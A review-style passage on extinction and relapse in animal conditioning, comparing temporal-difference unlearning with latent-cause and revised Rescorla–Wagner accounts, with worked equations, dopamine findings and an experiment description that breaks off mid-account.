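# Temporal-Difference and Latent-Cause Models of Extinction and Relapse

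## Extinction, relapse and the two explanations

Extinction is the fading of a learned response after the event the animal expects stops happening. In the usual laboratory example, an experimenter puts a rat in a small chamber, sounds a tone and then gives the rat an electric shock to the feet. After a few pairings, the rat freezes whenever the tone begins. The experimenter then keeps sounding the tone without the shocks, and the rat freezes a little less each time until it ignores the tone. Some weeks later, the experimenter puts the rat back in the chamber and sounds the tone, and the rat freezes again even though it has received no shocks in the meantime.

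Any such return of an extinguished response is a relapse. Relapse matters in the clinic because exposure therapy, the standard treatment for phobias, relies on extinction. The patient faces the feared thing repeatedly without harm. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, put the share of patients who improve at first and later relapse at roughly 19 to 62%.

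Relapse is also a puzzle for theories of learning, because it is not obvious what happened to the rat's knowledge of the shock while the rat was calm. One explanation, from temporal-difference learning (a family of learning rules used in both psychology and machine learning), is that the rat gradually unlearned the connection between the tone and the shock. The other, from latent-cause models, is that the rat inferred it was in a different situation without shocks and kept what it had learned about the old one.

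### Cues, actions and contexts

In this example, the tone is the cue and the shock is the outcome. Researchers call them the conditioned stimulus and the unconditioned stimulus. Outcomes can also be pleasant, such as food. The word "extinction" is commonly used both for the procedure of presenting the cue without the outcome and for the fall in responding that follows.

In Pavlovian learning, the outcome follows the cue whatever the animal does. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned to salivate to a metronome that came before food. In instrumental (or operant) learning, the outcome depends on an action, as when a rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet. To extinguish lever pressing, the experimenter leaves the lever in place and stops the pellets. The two kinds of learning differ in their psychology and brain mechanisms, but Anselme and Güntürkün find strong parallels in how behaviour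 fades and returns.

Context means the background against which learning and extinction happen. In most rat experiments it is the chamber, with its walls, floor and smell. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, also counts drug state, mood, hunger, recent events and the passage of time. For instance, rats that lose a fear while under a tranquillizer show it again when they are off the drug. The risk of such a broad definition is that a theorist who can call anything a context can explain any relapse after the fact. Some findings do constrain the idea. In work with pigeons that Anselme and Güntürkün describe, responses returned most strongly for cues whose extinction had begun close to the time the surroundings changed, and did not return when the two events were far apart. The birds apparently had to learn that the surroundings were relevant.

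### How an extinguished response comes back

Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response when the cue is presented again after a delay. Pavlov saw it in his dogs after breaks of minutes to hours. In animals, the effect grows with longer delays and shrinks over repeated rounds of extinction. The evidence in people is less clear. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, examined 242 articles and found that most experimenters wait about 24 hours, a delay that may also give the strongest effects. They regard the mechanism as less well understood than those of the other forms of relapse.

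Renewal is the return of a response after a change of context. Researchers label its versions by the contexts used for training, extinction and test, in that order.

- In ABA renewal the experimenter trains the animal in context A, extinguishes the response in context B and tests it back in A.
- In ABC renewal the test takes place in a third context, where the animal has met neither the outcome nor its absence.
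- In AAB renewal training and extinction share one context, and the test takes place in a new one.

ABA renewal is the strongest of these and AAB the hardest to detect. ABC renewal is more useful for theory than ABA because the test context has no history of shocks that could make the animal afraid of it. Leaving the extinction context is therefore enough to bring back some of the fear. Renewal is not simply the result of too few extinction trials. Bouton cites experiments in which it survived more than 160 trials, and one in which it was as strong after 100 trials as after 20.

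Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after the animal receives the outcome alone. The experimenter extinguishes fear of the tone, gives a few shocks without the tone, and sounds the tone later, often the next day. In Bouton's experiments, the fear came back only if the animal had received those shocks in the place where it was tested. An instrumental response can return in the same way, as when one injection of cocaine starts a rat working for the drug again. Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues (2026) note in *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* that addiction researchers have also used "reinstatement" for relapses triggered by cues, stress or a change of place.

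Rapid reacquisition, or savings, means relearning a response after extinction faster than it was first learned. Experimenters measure it by pairing the cue and outcome again and counting the pairings needed for the response to return. For example, rabbits that have learned and then lost an eye-blink response to a cue regain it sooner than other rabbits learn it to a new cue. Rapid reacquisition is the least dependable of the four effects. After long extinction, animals can relearn fears and taste aversions more slowly than they first learned them, and Bouton found that relearning can be slow even when other tests show that the first memory survives.

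### What is stored and what is expressed

An animal that has stopped responding to a cue may have lost the association between the cue and the outcome, or it may have kept the association without expressing it. Behaviour at the end of extinction does not show which has happened, because the animal ignores the cue in either case. Each of the four relapse procedures then changes the date, the place or the recent history of outcomes, and tests whether the animal still has the association.

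*Learned together, extinguished apart* reports an experiment in which two groups of rats learned to fear a light. One group then had ordinary extinction, and the other had a reminder of the light before extinction. The groups froze equally little by the end of the session and were still alike a day later. At 24 days, fear had recovered in the rats given ordinary extinction but not in those given the reminder. The experiment shows that two groups can match a day after extinction and differ three weeks later, but it is poor grounds for recommending reminders, because other laboratories have had mixed results with them.

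A short delay before testing can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. In *Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating*, mice that had extinction in several places froze less in new surroundings after two days than mice that had it in one place, but this advantage was gone after 30 days.

If a response returns after extinction without any new pairing of cue and outcome, some of the original learning must have survived, but if it doesn't return, the learning may be gone or the animal may have learned very firmly not to respond. Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking Extinction*, point out that researchers have no positive sign of erasure and can only look for the absence of recovery. They add that recovery is rarely complete, which could mean partial erasure, and that one association has several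 parts. Extinction might remove the emotional part of a memory and leave the sensory part intact.

Whether extinction erases fear also seems to depend on age and timing. Quirk and Mueller (2008), in *Neural Mechanisms of Extinction Learning and Retrieval*, reviewed evidence suggesting that extinction erases fear in 16-day-old rats but leaves it intact in rats only a week older. They also cite behavioural data that point to erasure when extinction begins within minutes of the original learning. A good theory therefore has to allow for both outcomes and predict when each occurs, even though adult animals usually relapse after ordinary extinction.

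### Unlearning, or a new situation

A temporal-difference learner stores a number for each cue or action, representing the reward or harm it expects to follow. This number is a cached value, so the learner keeps it without any record of the experiences behind it. Whenever events turn out better or worse than expected, the difference (the prediction error) moves the number towards what happened. Omitting the shock therefore moves the tone's value back towards zero, and responding fades because the learner expects less harm.

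The temporal-difference account explains the gradual decline during extinction with a simple mechanism. It also fits the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, whose firing resembles a prediction error, rising when an unexpected reward arrives and dipping when an expected one fails to come. But the account has trouble explaining relapse. Once the tone's value has returned to zero, the learner can't distinguish a tone with a long history of shocks from one that never predicted anything, so nothing remains to recover with time or a change of room. Dunsmoor and colleagues make this criticism of the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model, an older theory of conditioning that relies on the same kind of error correction, and it applies equally to the simplest form of temporal-difference learning.

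Bouton proposes instead that extinction is new learning, stored alongside the old. After extinction the tone has two meanings, "shock" and "no shock", and the context determines which one the animal retrieves, much as a shout of "Fire!" means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. What an animal learns first about a cue carries over well to new places and later times, whereas what it learns second stays tied to the context where it was learned. On this account, the old response therefore tends to return when the animal leaves the extinction context, including in ABC renewal. If the passage of time also changes the context, spontaneous recovery is renewal in a new time instead of a new place. Bouton supports this reading with experiments in which a small cue from the extinction sessions, presented again just before the test, weakened both renewal and spontaneous recovery. If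 extinction were only unlearning, such a reminder should have no effect.

Latent-cause models express a similar idea as a theory of inference. The learner assumes that hidden situations, called latent causes (or "latent states" in some papers), produce the events it observes, and it groups its experiences by the situation that probably produced them. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (2022) describes a dangerous cause, active during fear conditioning, and a safe cause, active during extinction. A run of tones without shocks fits the dangerous cause so badly that the learner infers a new cause and associates the absence of shock with it. The value stored under the dangerous cause does not change. At a later test, the rat's behaviour depends on which cause it infers is active, and returning to the original chamber or receiving a new shock can make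 it infer the dangerous cause again.

Latent-cause models allow for unlearning. If the learner attributes the missing shocks to the old cause, the value stored for that cause falls, as it would in temporal-difference learning. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* notes that whether a memory is erased or kept therefore depends on the inference made during extinction, but argues that such models fail to explain some cases of erasure. Dunsmoor and colleagues list beliefs that could each calm the rat: that the tone no longer predicts shock, that it predicts shock less reliably than before, or that it predicts shock as well as ever but something else is preventing the shock for now. Only with the last belief should the rat be ready to freeze as soon as whatever is preventing the shock is gone.

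The disagreement is therefore fairly narrow. Both accounts let experience revise values, but they differ on whether a learner whose expectations fail changes the existing value or keeps it and adds a new entry, which some models call state splitting.

### Values that depend on a payoff

Instrumental value is the value that a state or action has only because it leads to reward. For example, a lever that delivers food pellets has only instrumental value to a hungry rat. The term is broader than instrumental learning, since a learner can come to value a place or an object as well as its own actions.

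Suppose the cupboard is now empty and the learner stops picking up the key. It may have lowered the key's value to zero over many unrewarded trips. Or it may believe that this is a period of empty cupboards and still value the key for periods when they are full. An observer sees an unused key in both cases. The two explanations predict different behavior when the learner moves to another house or comes across some food, because only the second gives it a reason to reach for the key before it has found the cupboard full again. The same ambiguity arises with the rat's tone, where the outcome is a shock instead of a reward, and with any artificial agent that learns from reward which actions and objects are worth pursuing.

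Lever pressing does relapse in this way. Bouton describes rats that pressed a lever for an intravenous mixture of heroin and cocaine and then went through 20 extinction sessions, in which pressing produced nothing. Some had these sessions in the training chamber and others in a different one, and pressing declined at the same rate in both groups. The rats that had extinction in the different chamber then returned to the original one and, still without any drug, pressed about as much as they had at the start of extinction.

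However, drugs may make instrumental values look more durable than they usually are. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues report that alcohol seeking held steady across repeated renewal tests, while sucrose seeking tended to decline. Dunsmoor and colleagues thought that instrumental extinction had been studied far too little. Most of the evidence that separates the two accounts still comes from studies of fear in animals rather than instrumental behaviour.

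## How temporal-difference learning unlearns a value

Temporal-difference learning extends the 1972 model of Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, which divides an animal's experience into trials. On each trial the animal expects some amount of the outcome, and afterwards it corrects that expectation in proportion to the size of its mistake:

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

V is the associative strength of a cue, or how strongly the cue makes the animal expect the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on this trial. λ is the strength the outcome can support. It is positive, often 1, when the shock or food arrives, and 0 when neither does. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the prediction error the animal corrects on each trial. Absent cues keep their strength. The model does not specify how V turns into behaviour. *The Role of the Lateral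 Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission* treats V as an estimate of either the vigour or the probability of a response.

The animal compares the outcome with the combined strength of all the cues present, so a cue can lose strength even while rewards continue. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives the example of overexpectation. An experimenter pairs two cues with the same reward on separate trials until each has a strength of 1, then presents them together with a single reward. The animal expects 2 and gets 1, so the error is −1 and both cues weaken. Rescorla found this effect in 1970. In this model, a cue weakens when the outcome is less than expected, and omitting the outcome is the simplest way to arrange that.

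### From trials to sequences

The Rescorla–Wagner model cannot explain how value spreads backwards along a sequence of events. If a light already predicts food, and a tone is then followed by the light but no food, animals start responding to the tone too. The model predicts no such learning, because λ is 0 on every trial with the tone. Temporal-difference learning explains it by counting the light's learned value as part of the tone's outcome.

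It describes experience as a series of states, where a state is the learner's situation at one moment, such as "tone on" or "standing at the lever". The value V(s) is the total reward the learner expects from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Each time the learner moves from a state s to the next state s′, it calculates a prediction error and corrects the value of the state it has just left:

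δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here r is the reward received on the move, and V(s′) is the value of the new state, or 0 if the episode ends there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward is worth when it is one step further away. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier. The arrow means the new number replaces the old one. For shocks, r can be negative, or V can stand for expected harm instead of expected reward.

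The sum r + γV(s′) is a second estimate of the value of s, made one step later using the reward and next state the learner has just observed. The learner moves its first estimate towards the second without waiting for the episode to end. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the rule reduces to Rescorla and Wagner's.

An agent that has to choose what to do can store a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a):

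Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a is the action the agent took in s, and a′ is the action it takes next. This version is called Sarsa, after the five symbols s, a, r, s′ and a′. Q-learning, a widely used alternative, replaces Q(s′, a′) with the highest action value available in s′. Both change only the value of the action the agent has just taken. For the rat at the lever, the instrumental value of pressing is the number stored for "press" in that chamber.

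### Extinction as learning with the sign reversed

Take a single cue followed by either one reward or nothing, after which the trial ends. The prediction error is then simply r − V. If V starts at 0 and a reward of 1 follows every time, the error is positive, and after n trials V has risen to 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If the rewards then stop, the error becomes −V. Each trial removes a fraction α of whatever is left, so that after n unrewarded trials

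Vₙ = V₀(1 − α)ⁿ

where V₀ is the value at the start of extinction. With α = 0.1, twenty rewarded trials take V from 0 to 0.88, and twenty unrewarded trials take it from 1 down to 0.12. The same equation produces both curves, and the model needs no separate process for extinction. It also explains why responding falls quickly at first and then more slowly, since the errors shrink along with the value.

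A value learned in this way is an average of past outcomes that gives less weight to older ones. With α = 0.1, the latest outcome has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9% and the one before that 8.1%. After twenty omissions, all the earlier rewards together have a weight of 12%. A cue that brought food every time and then failed twenty times can therefore have the same value as one that has always brought food about one time in eight.

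### A two-step chain

The values of states earlier in a sequence take longer to fall. In the earlier example, the learner picks up a key to open a cupboard that used to contain a reward of 1. Let s1 be the state of holding the key and s2 the state of standing at the open cupboard. With γ = 0.9, full training gives V(s2) = 1 and V(s1) = 0.9. Holding the key has never brought reward directly, so its value comes entirely from the state it leads to.

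Now the cupboard is empty. The table shows three trials with α = 0.5, a high learning rate that keeps the arithmetic short. The learner updates each state's value as it leaves that state, first s1 and then s2.

| Unrewarded trial | Error on leaving s1 | V(s1) | Error on leaving s2 | V(s2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extinction | – | 0.9 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 0.675 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
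| 3 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.125 |

On the first trial, the learner moves from the key to a cupboard that it still values at 1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so the key's value, V(s1), stays at 0.9. The learner then finds the cupboard empty and halves the cupboard's value, V(s2), to 0.5. On the second trial, the error at the key is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.45, and V(s1) starts to fall.

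After three trials the key is worth 0.45 and the cupboard 0.125. A key that is useful only for opening this cupboard should then be worth about 0.11, so its stored value is four times what it should be. By the tenth trial both values are below 0.01. In a longer chain the correction moves back one state per trial, so the first steps of the routine are the last to lose their value. Some versions of temporal-difference learning shorten the lag by keeping a brief trace of recently visited states and correcting all of them at once, so the key would begin to lose value on the first trial.

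### What the plain model predicts about relapse

*The computational nature of memory modification* sums up the prediction of Rescorla–Wagner and similar models as "extinction is unlearning", and adds that researchers widely regard this prediction as wrong. The equations show what the model predicts for each kind of relapse, and why.

Under this model, spontaneous recovery should not happen. V(s) changes only when the learner leaves state s and calculates an error. A rat that spends three weeks in its home cage never hears the tone, so the tone's value does not change. Adding ordinary forgetting would not explain the recovery, because it would push the value further towards zero, whereas the rat's fear increases.

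Whether the model predicts renewal depends on how its states are defined. If the state is just "tone on", the tone has the same value in every room, so moving the rat cannot bring back its fear. If "tone in room A" and "tone in room B" are separate states, extinction in B leaves the value for A untouched, and the rat freezes again when it returns to A. But then the rat should not fear the tone in B to begin with, and rats usually do, because a first-learned fear carries over well to new places. ABC renewal is even harder to explain with separate states, because "tone in room C" has no learned value. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* does better by treating the room as a separate cue that can come to predict the absence of shock.

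The model also fails to predict reinstatement when the tone is the only cue. A shock without the tone can change only the values of the states the rat passes through at the time, so the tone's value stays where extinction left it.

Savings are possible only if extinction was incomplete. Suppose a response counts as learned when V reaches 0.5, with α = 0.1 and rewards of 1. A new cue starts from 0 and needs seven pairings. After twenty extinction trials, a cue starts from 0.12 and needs six. After fifty, its value is about 0.005 and it needs seven, the same as a new cue. The saving can be larger if the animal stops responding well before the value reaches zero. If it responds only when V is above 0.3, it stops after 12 unrewarded trials, with V at 0.28. One reward then restores the response, whereas a new cue would need four.

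The usual defence of the unlearning account is a hidden remainder of this kind, which is a plausible explanation of rapid reacquisition. Gupta, Vig and Noelle (2011) argue that it cannot explain spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement, or the finding that a second extinction goes faster than the first. The remainder is also too small to explain relapse in many experiments. In the work that Bouton cites, renewal survived more than 160 extinction trials, after which a learner with α = 0.1 would have kept less than a ten-millionth of the original value. A much lower learning rate would leave more, but then the animal should still have been responding when extinction ended.

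### Values that no experience corrects

Everything so far assumes that the learner keeps returning to the state. If it stops, the state's value stops changing, because the rule corrects only the values of states the learner visits and actions it tries. The proofs that these methods converge to the correct values require the learner to keep sampling every state or action.

This matters most for an agent that chooses its own actions. Suppose the learner with the key can also take a sure reward of 0.3 elsewhere, and always picks the option with the higher stored value. It makes four trips to the empty cupboard, during which V(s1) falls from 0.9 to 0.28, and then switches to the sure reward. As long as that reward continues, the learner never picks up the key, so the key's value stays at 0.28, although the true value is 0. If the sure reward later stops, one unrewarded choice cuts that option's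 value to 0.15, and the learner goes back to the key. It makes two more unrewarded trips before the key's value drops below 0.15.

Even the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, with no hidden situations, can produce what an observer would call a relapse. The old action returns when the alternative gets worse, because the old action's value was never fully corrected. A delay or a change of room alone would not bring it back. This mechanism also cannot explain relapse in Pavlovian extinction, where the experimenter presents the cue regardless of what the animal does.

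Designers of artificial agents usually limit the problem by making the agent sometimes act at random. An agent that picks at random between two actions on one trial in ten will try the worse one on about 5% of trials. With α = 0.1, it needs 20 tries to reduce an outdated value to 12% of its original size, which takes about 400 trials. Avoidance preserves fear in the same way, because an animal that stays away from a place where it once received shocks never makes the uneventful visits that would teach it that the shocks have stopped.

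Animals can sometimes correct the value of an action without taking it again. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then removed the lever and gave some of them free pellets followed by injections that made them ill. When the lever returned but no longer delivered pellets, those rats pressed less than the others from the start. They had never experienced illness after a press, so a cached value for pressing could not have changed. The rats seem to have worked out that pressing led to something they no longer wanted. Adams (1982) found that this effect depended on the amount of training. After the pellets had made them ill, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed much less, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing. A cached value therefore looks like a better model of a well-practised habit than of a recently learned action.

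Pavlovian learning provides a similar exception. Rashotte and colleagues (1977) trained animals to respond to one cue that predicted food, and then to a second cue that predicted the first. They then extinguished the first cue by presenting it without food or the second cue, and responding to the second cue fell as well. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* points out that standard temporal-difference learning cannot explain this result. A probabilistic version can, because it also tracks how the values of the cues vary together, and lowers the second when it lowers the first.

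### Dopamine as a prediction error

The plain temporal-difference model handles relapse badly, but it is influential, in large part because its prediction error matches the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that the burst after a better reward than predicted lasts only one or two tenths of a second in most of these neurons, and that a reward exactly as predicted doesn't change their firing.

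Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found the pattern in monkeys working for drops of apple juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light signalled the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead. When the researchers added an earlier signal, one second before the light, the firing moved to that signal. The equation for δ produces the same sequence. When fully predicted juice arrives, r = V(s) and the error is zero. The first signal comes without warning and raises the learner's expectation from almost nothing, so δ is positive although no juice has arrived. The Rescorla–Wagner model can't produce this error at the signal because it compares expectation and outcome only once per trial.

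If the juice fails to come, r is 0, the error is −V(s), and the neurons' firing dips below its normal rate. *Timing and expectation of reward* describes this dip as a complete pause shortly after the reward was due, so the neurons must have access to a prediction of when the reward will come as well as whether it will. The simplest model, which only counts the seconds from the cue, does not fully match the neurons' timing. When a reward comes early, the neurons fire as if it were a surprise but do not pause at the usual time. The model would still predict a reward at that time and register a second error.

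Other experiments tested the match quantitatively. If the prediction is a fading average, a dopamine neuron's response to a reward should depend on earlier rewards, with weights that shrink by a constant fraction per trial. Bayer and Glimcher (2005) found weights of that shape. Eshel and colleagues (2015) showed that expectation reduces the neurons' response by subtraction, as in the equation, rather than by division. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps in which the firing of monkey dopamine neurons closely followed the difference between the sum of future rewards and the monkey's prediction of that sum. More recently, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* places the subtraction in a circuit between a group of neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and the dopamine neurons that project back there.

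All of this evidence is correlational, and *The Dopamine Prediction Error* notes that for a long time there was little other evidence. That changed with optogenetics, a technique for switching chosen neurons on or off with light. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) switched on rats' dopamine neurons when an expected reward failed to arrive, replacing the natural dip in firing with a burst. The rats kept responding when they would normally have begun to stop, as expected if negative errors drive unlearning.

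Fear extinction works the same way with the sign reversed, since a missing shock is better than expected. Salinas-Hernández, Vogel and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons drive fear extinction learning*, recorded dopamine neurons in mice and found that they fired when the shock did not come, mainly at the start of extinction, when the missing shock was still a surprise. Silencing the neurons at those moments impaired extinction, and stimulating them sped it up.

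There is therefore good evidence that a prediction error drives extinction, but much weaker evidence that the error erases a stored value. A learner that infers a new situation also has to detect that its expectation has failed, and a dip in dopamine could be the signal that prompts the inference. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* goes further and questions whether dopamine writes values at all. It reports three experiments in which dopamine neurons were stimulated while rats were learning which events followed which. The rats learned to associate the cues before the stimulation with the particular events that came next, but the cues did not gain value of their own.

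*Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* reports a second type of dopamine neuron in rats that fires more, instead of dipping, when an expected reward is missing, and links this firing to the animal's effort to get the next reward. Song and Fellous (2014), in *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards*, note that temporal-difference models capture dopamine activity well when a guaranteed reward stops, but less well when the reward had been probabilistic. *Neural correlates of appetitive extinction learning* found no significant response to missing rewards in pigeons' brain scans, although earlier recordings from single neurons in pigeons had detected such a signal and tracked its shift to earlier points in the trial.

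Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, still rank the hypothesis among the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though they acknowledge that it is controversial. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* proposes instead that dopamine released at a reward lets the animal revise what it has learned about which cues came before the reward.

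## Explaining relapse with prediction errors and no hidden causes

Samuel Paskewitz, Joel Stoddard and Matt Jones argue in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* that a learner driven only by prediction errors can relapse. Many researchers disagree. Rajagopal and Polk (2024), for example, write in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* that Rescorla–Wagner and temporal-difference models treat extinction as unlearning that ignores the context. Paskewitz and his colleagues point out that the 1972 paper by Rescorla and Wagner counted the experimental room as one of the cues, although later users of the model often left it out. With the room included, the errors that reduce fear of the tone can also protect part of that fear.

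### How a room becomes a safety signal

If the room is a cue, the rat's expectation of shock is the tone's strength plus the room's strength, and the same prediction error changes both. Suppose training in room A has raised the tone's strength to 1, and the experimenter then extinguishes the fear in room B, whose strength starts at 0. The table uses a learning rate of 0.3 for both cues, the rate in most of the simulations by Paskewitz and colleagues.

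| Unshocked trial in room B | Shock expected | Tone afterwards | Room B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.53 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.51 | −0.49 |

On the first trial, the rat is as afraid in room B as it was in room A, which matches the finding that newly learned fear carries over well to new places. After a few more trials, the tone's strength settles at 0.5 and the room's at −0.5. These cancel out, so the rat expects no shock. There is then no prediction error, so the tone keeps its remaining strength. Room B has become a conditioned inhibitor, or safety signal. If the experimenter now sounds the tone in room C, which has a strength of 0, the rat's prediction is 0.5 and it is afraid again.

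The tone keeps exactly half its strength only because the two learning rates are equal. In general,

share kept = α(room) / [α(tone) + α(room)]

If the rat learns about the room a quarter as fast as about the tone, the tone keeps 20% of its associative strength. The formula does not include the number of trials, so it can explain renewal even after 160 extinction trials.

But the rat also sits in room B without the tone between trials. Under the 1972 rule, a room with a strength of −0.5 makes the rat expect less than no shock, so receiving no shock produces a positive error and the room's strength rises back towards 0. The next tone frightens the rat again and loses more strength, and with enough trials both the tone and the room end up at 0. The common criticism is therefore correct about the original rule, even with the room included, if the rule also applies between trials.

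Paskewitz and colleagues avoid this by not letting the expectation fall below zero. The rat then makes no prediction error during the intervals, and the room remains a safety signal. Independent evidence supports this change, since Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla found that repeatedly presenting an inhibitory cue on its own did not weaken it.

The revised model produces all three kinds of renewal. Suppose training has left the tone at 0.9 and room A at 0.1, because the rat received its shocks there. Leaving out the intervals, the model predicts the following:

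| Design | Tone after extinction | Strength of test room | Shock expected at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| ABC | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| AAB | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The order is right, with AAB the weakest, but the differences are small, as they were in the published simulations.

By the same arithmetic, extinction should work better when it is carried out in several places. Each new room starts without any inhibition, so the tone frightens the rat again and loses half of its remaining strength. After three rooms its strength is 0.125, compared with 0.5 after one. This loss should be permanent, because the tone's own strength has changed. The model therefore doesn't explain why the mice described earlier, which had extinction in several places, had lost their advantage after 30 days.

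### Shocks and delays

Reinstatement needs no further assumption. After extinction in room B, the rat expects no shock there, so a shock without the tone produces an error of 1 and raises the room's strength from −0.5 to −0.2. The tone now makes the rat expect 0.3. A second shock raises the room's strength to 0.1 and the expectation to 0.6. Shocks in another room would leave room B at −0.5, which fits Bouton's finding that reinstatement requires shocks in the room where the rat is tested. But the explanation requires the strengths of the room and the tone to be added together, and *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior* (Bouton, Todd and colleagues, 2011) describes the evidence for this as sparse.

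To explain spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues also assume that inhibition fades with time while fear does not. In their simulations, negative strengths shrink by 0.2% at each time step. After 1,000 steps, room B's −0.5 has become about −0.07, and the tone makes the rat expect 0.43 although nothing has happened in the meantime. Inhibition has to fade faster than fear, because if both faded at the same rate they would continue to cancel out.

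Research outside extinction also supports this assumption. Hendersen trained animals to fear one cue and to treat another as a sign of safety. Fear of the first cue was the same after 35 days as after one day, but the safety cue had become less effective at suppressing it.

Fading inhibition cannot explain recovery when the same animal undergoes extinction of two cues at different times. In experiments, the cue extinguished earlier recovers more, but in the model both cues share the same room and therefore the same faded inhibition. The model needs separate inhibition for each cue. Paskewitz and colleagues can produce this by giving each cue a duplicate that learns the inhibition from the start of extinction, but they accept that this is arbitrary and not a proper solution.

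Rajagopal and Polk build inhibition specific to each cue into their own model, ConFER. When an expected shock fails to come, the animal forms a separate extinction memory for that cue and links it to the room. The link to the room fades with time, but the link between the cue and the shock does not. Fear of a cue extinguished earlier should therefore return more strongly, because its extinction memory's link to the room has had longer to fade. In ConFER, extinction never weakens the original fear memory, so the model can't explain cases in which extinction does seem to erase fear, as in very young rats.

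Paskewitz and colleagues did not simulate rapid reacquisition, but their model seems to predict it. In the worked example, one new pairing in room B raises the expectation from 0 to 0.6, the same as a first pairing with a new tone in a new room. But in the new room, half of the 0.6 belongs to the room, and most of that half disappears before the second pairing. With five steps between trials, as in most of their simulations, the expectation falls to 0.35. In room B, the pairing leaves the tone at 0.8 and the room at −0.2, so nothing disappears and the expectation stays at 0.6.

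### Does the room really become a safety signal?

If the extinction room is a safety signal, as the model implies, it should reduce fear of any cue, including one that never went through extinction. Paskewitz and colleagues cite one confirmation, and their supplementary simulations suggest that inhibition is detectable only under some conditions. But Bouton and colleagues list several experiments in which researchers tested extinction rooms for simple inhibition and found none.

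Experiments in people also count against it. In *Extinction may not result in occasion setting*, Nelson, Balea and colleagues report three experiments in which an extinguished response came back in a different context, even when another cue had been extinguished there. A context that inhibits responding to every cue should have suppressed the response. They also found that extinction in a context had no effect on a cue that had not itself been extinguished.

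An animal experiment that Paskewitz and colleagues simulate suggests the same conclusion. The experimenters extinguished fear of one cue in one room and of another cue in a second room, then tested some animals with the rooms swapped. Fear returned in these animals, even though both rooms should have been equally safe. The animals had apparently learned something about particular combinations of cue and room.

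Researchers call a context with this role a negative occasion setter. It signals that a particular cue will not lead to shock for now, but does not predict the absence of shock by itself. Nelson and colleagues found no sign that extinction contexts had this property either. Paskewitz and colleagues model the swapped rooms by adding a cue for each combination, such as "tone in room B", which gains and loses strength like any other. This reproduces the result, but it also means that part of the fear attaches to "tone in room A" during training. The model therefore predicts that the rat will be less afraid as soon as it leaves that room, but rats usually remain just as afraid.

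### Learning about whole patterns

John Pearce's configural model goes further. Instead of adding strengths for a tone, a room and their combination, the animal stores one strength for the whole pattern it encounters. When it meets a new pattern, it draws on old ones according to their similarity. For two patterns a and b, with nₐ and n_b elements and n_ab elements in common, the similarity is

S(a, b) = [n_ab / (√nₐ × √n_b)]ᵈ

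where d sets how sharply the animal distinguishes between patterns. With d = 2, "tone in room A" and "tone in room B" have a similarity of 1/4. A fear with a strength of 1 in room A therefore gives an expectation of only 0.25 in room B, and extinction there has to bring the new pattern down to just −0.25 to cancel it. In room C, the rat draws on a quarter of the original fear and a quarter of the inhibition, which gives 0.25 − 0.0625, or about 0.19. Fear returns.

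Bouton and colleagues argue that a configural account predicts neither ABC nor AAB renewal, because inhibition should carry over to a new room as well as fear does. In this example it does, but there is less inhibition than fear to carry over, so the model predicts ABC renewal. Their argument holds for AAB, because when training and extinction share a room, the animal meets the same pattern in both and extinction reverses the original learning.

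Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025), in *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*, compared Pearce's model with two versions of Rescorla and Wagner's. They recruited 207 students to play an online game, predicting whether an alien would look happy, sad or unchanged after eating certain foods. Different screen backgrounds served as contexts. They excluded 33 students who had not learned the predictions and analysed the other 174.

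Against background A, every player learned that a target food and a second food each usually produced the same reaction. Against background B, the foods stopped producing it. A control group saw the target alone on all 16 extinction trials, and a "super-extinction" group saw it with the second food on all 16. A "deepened-extinction" group saw the target alone on the first eight trials and with the second food on the last eight. Finally, every player saw the target alone against a new background, C.

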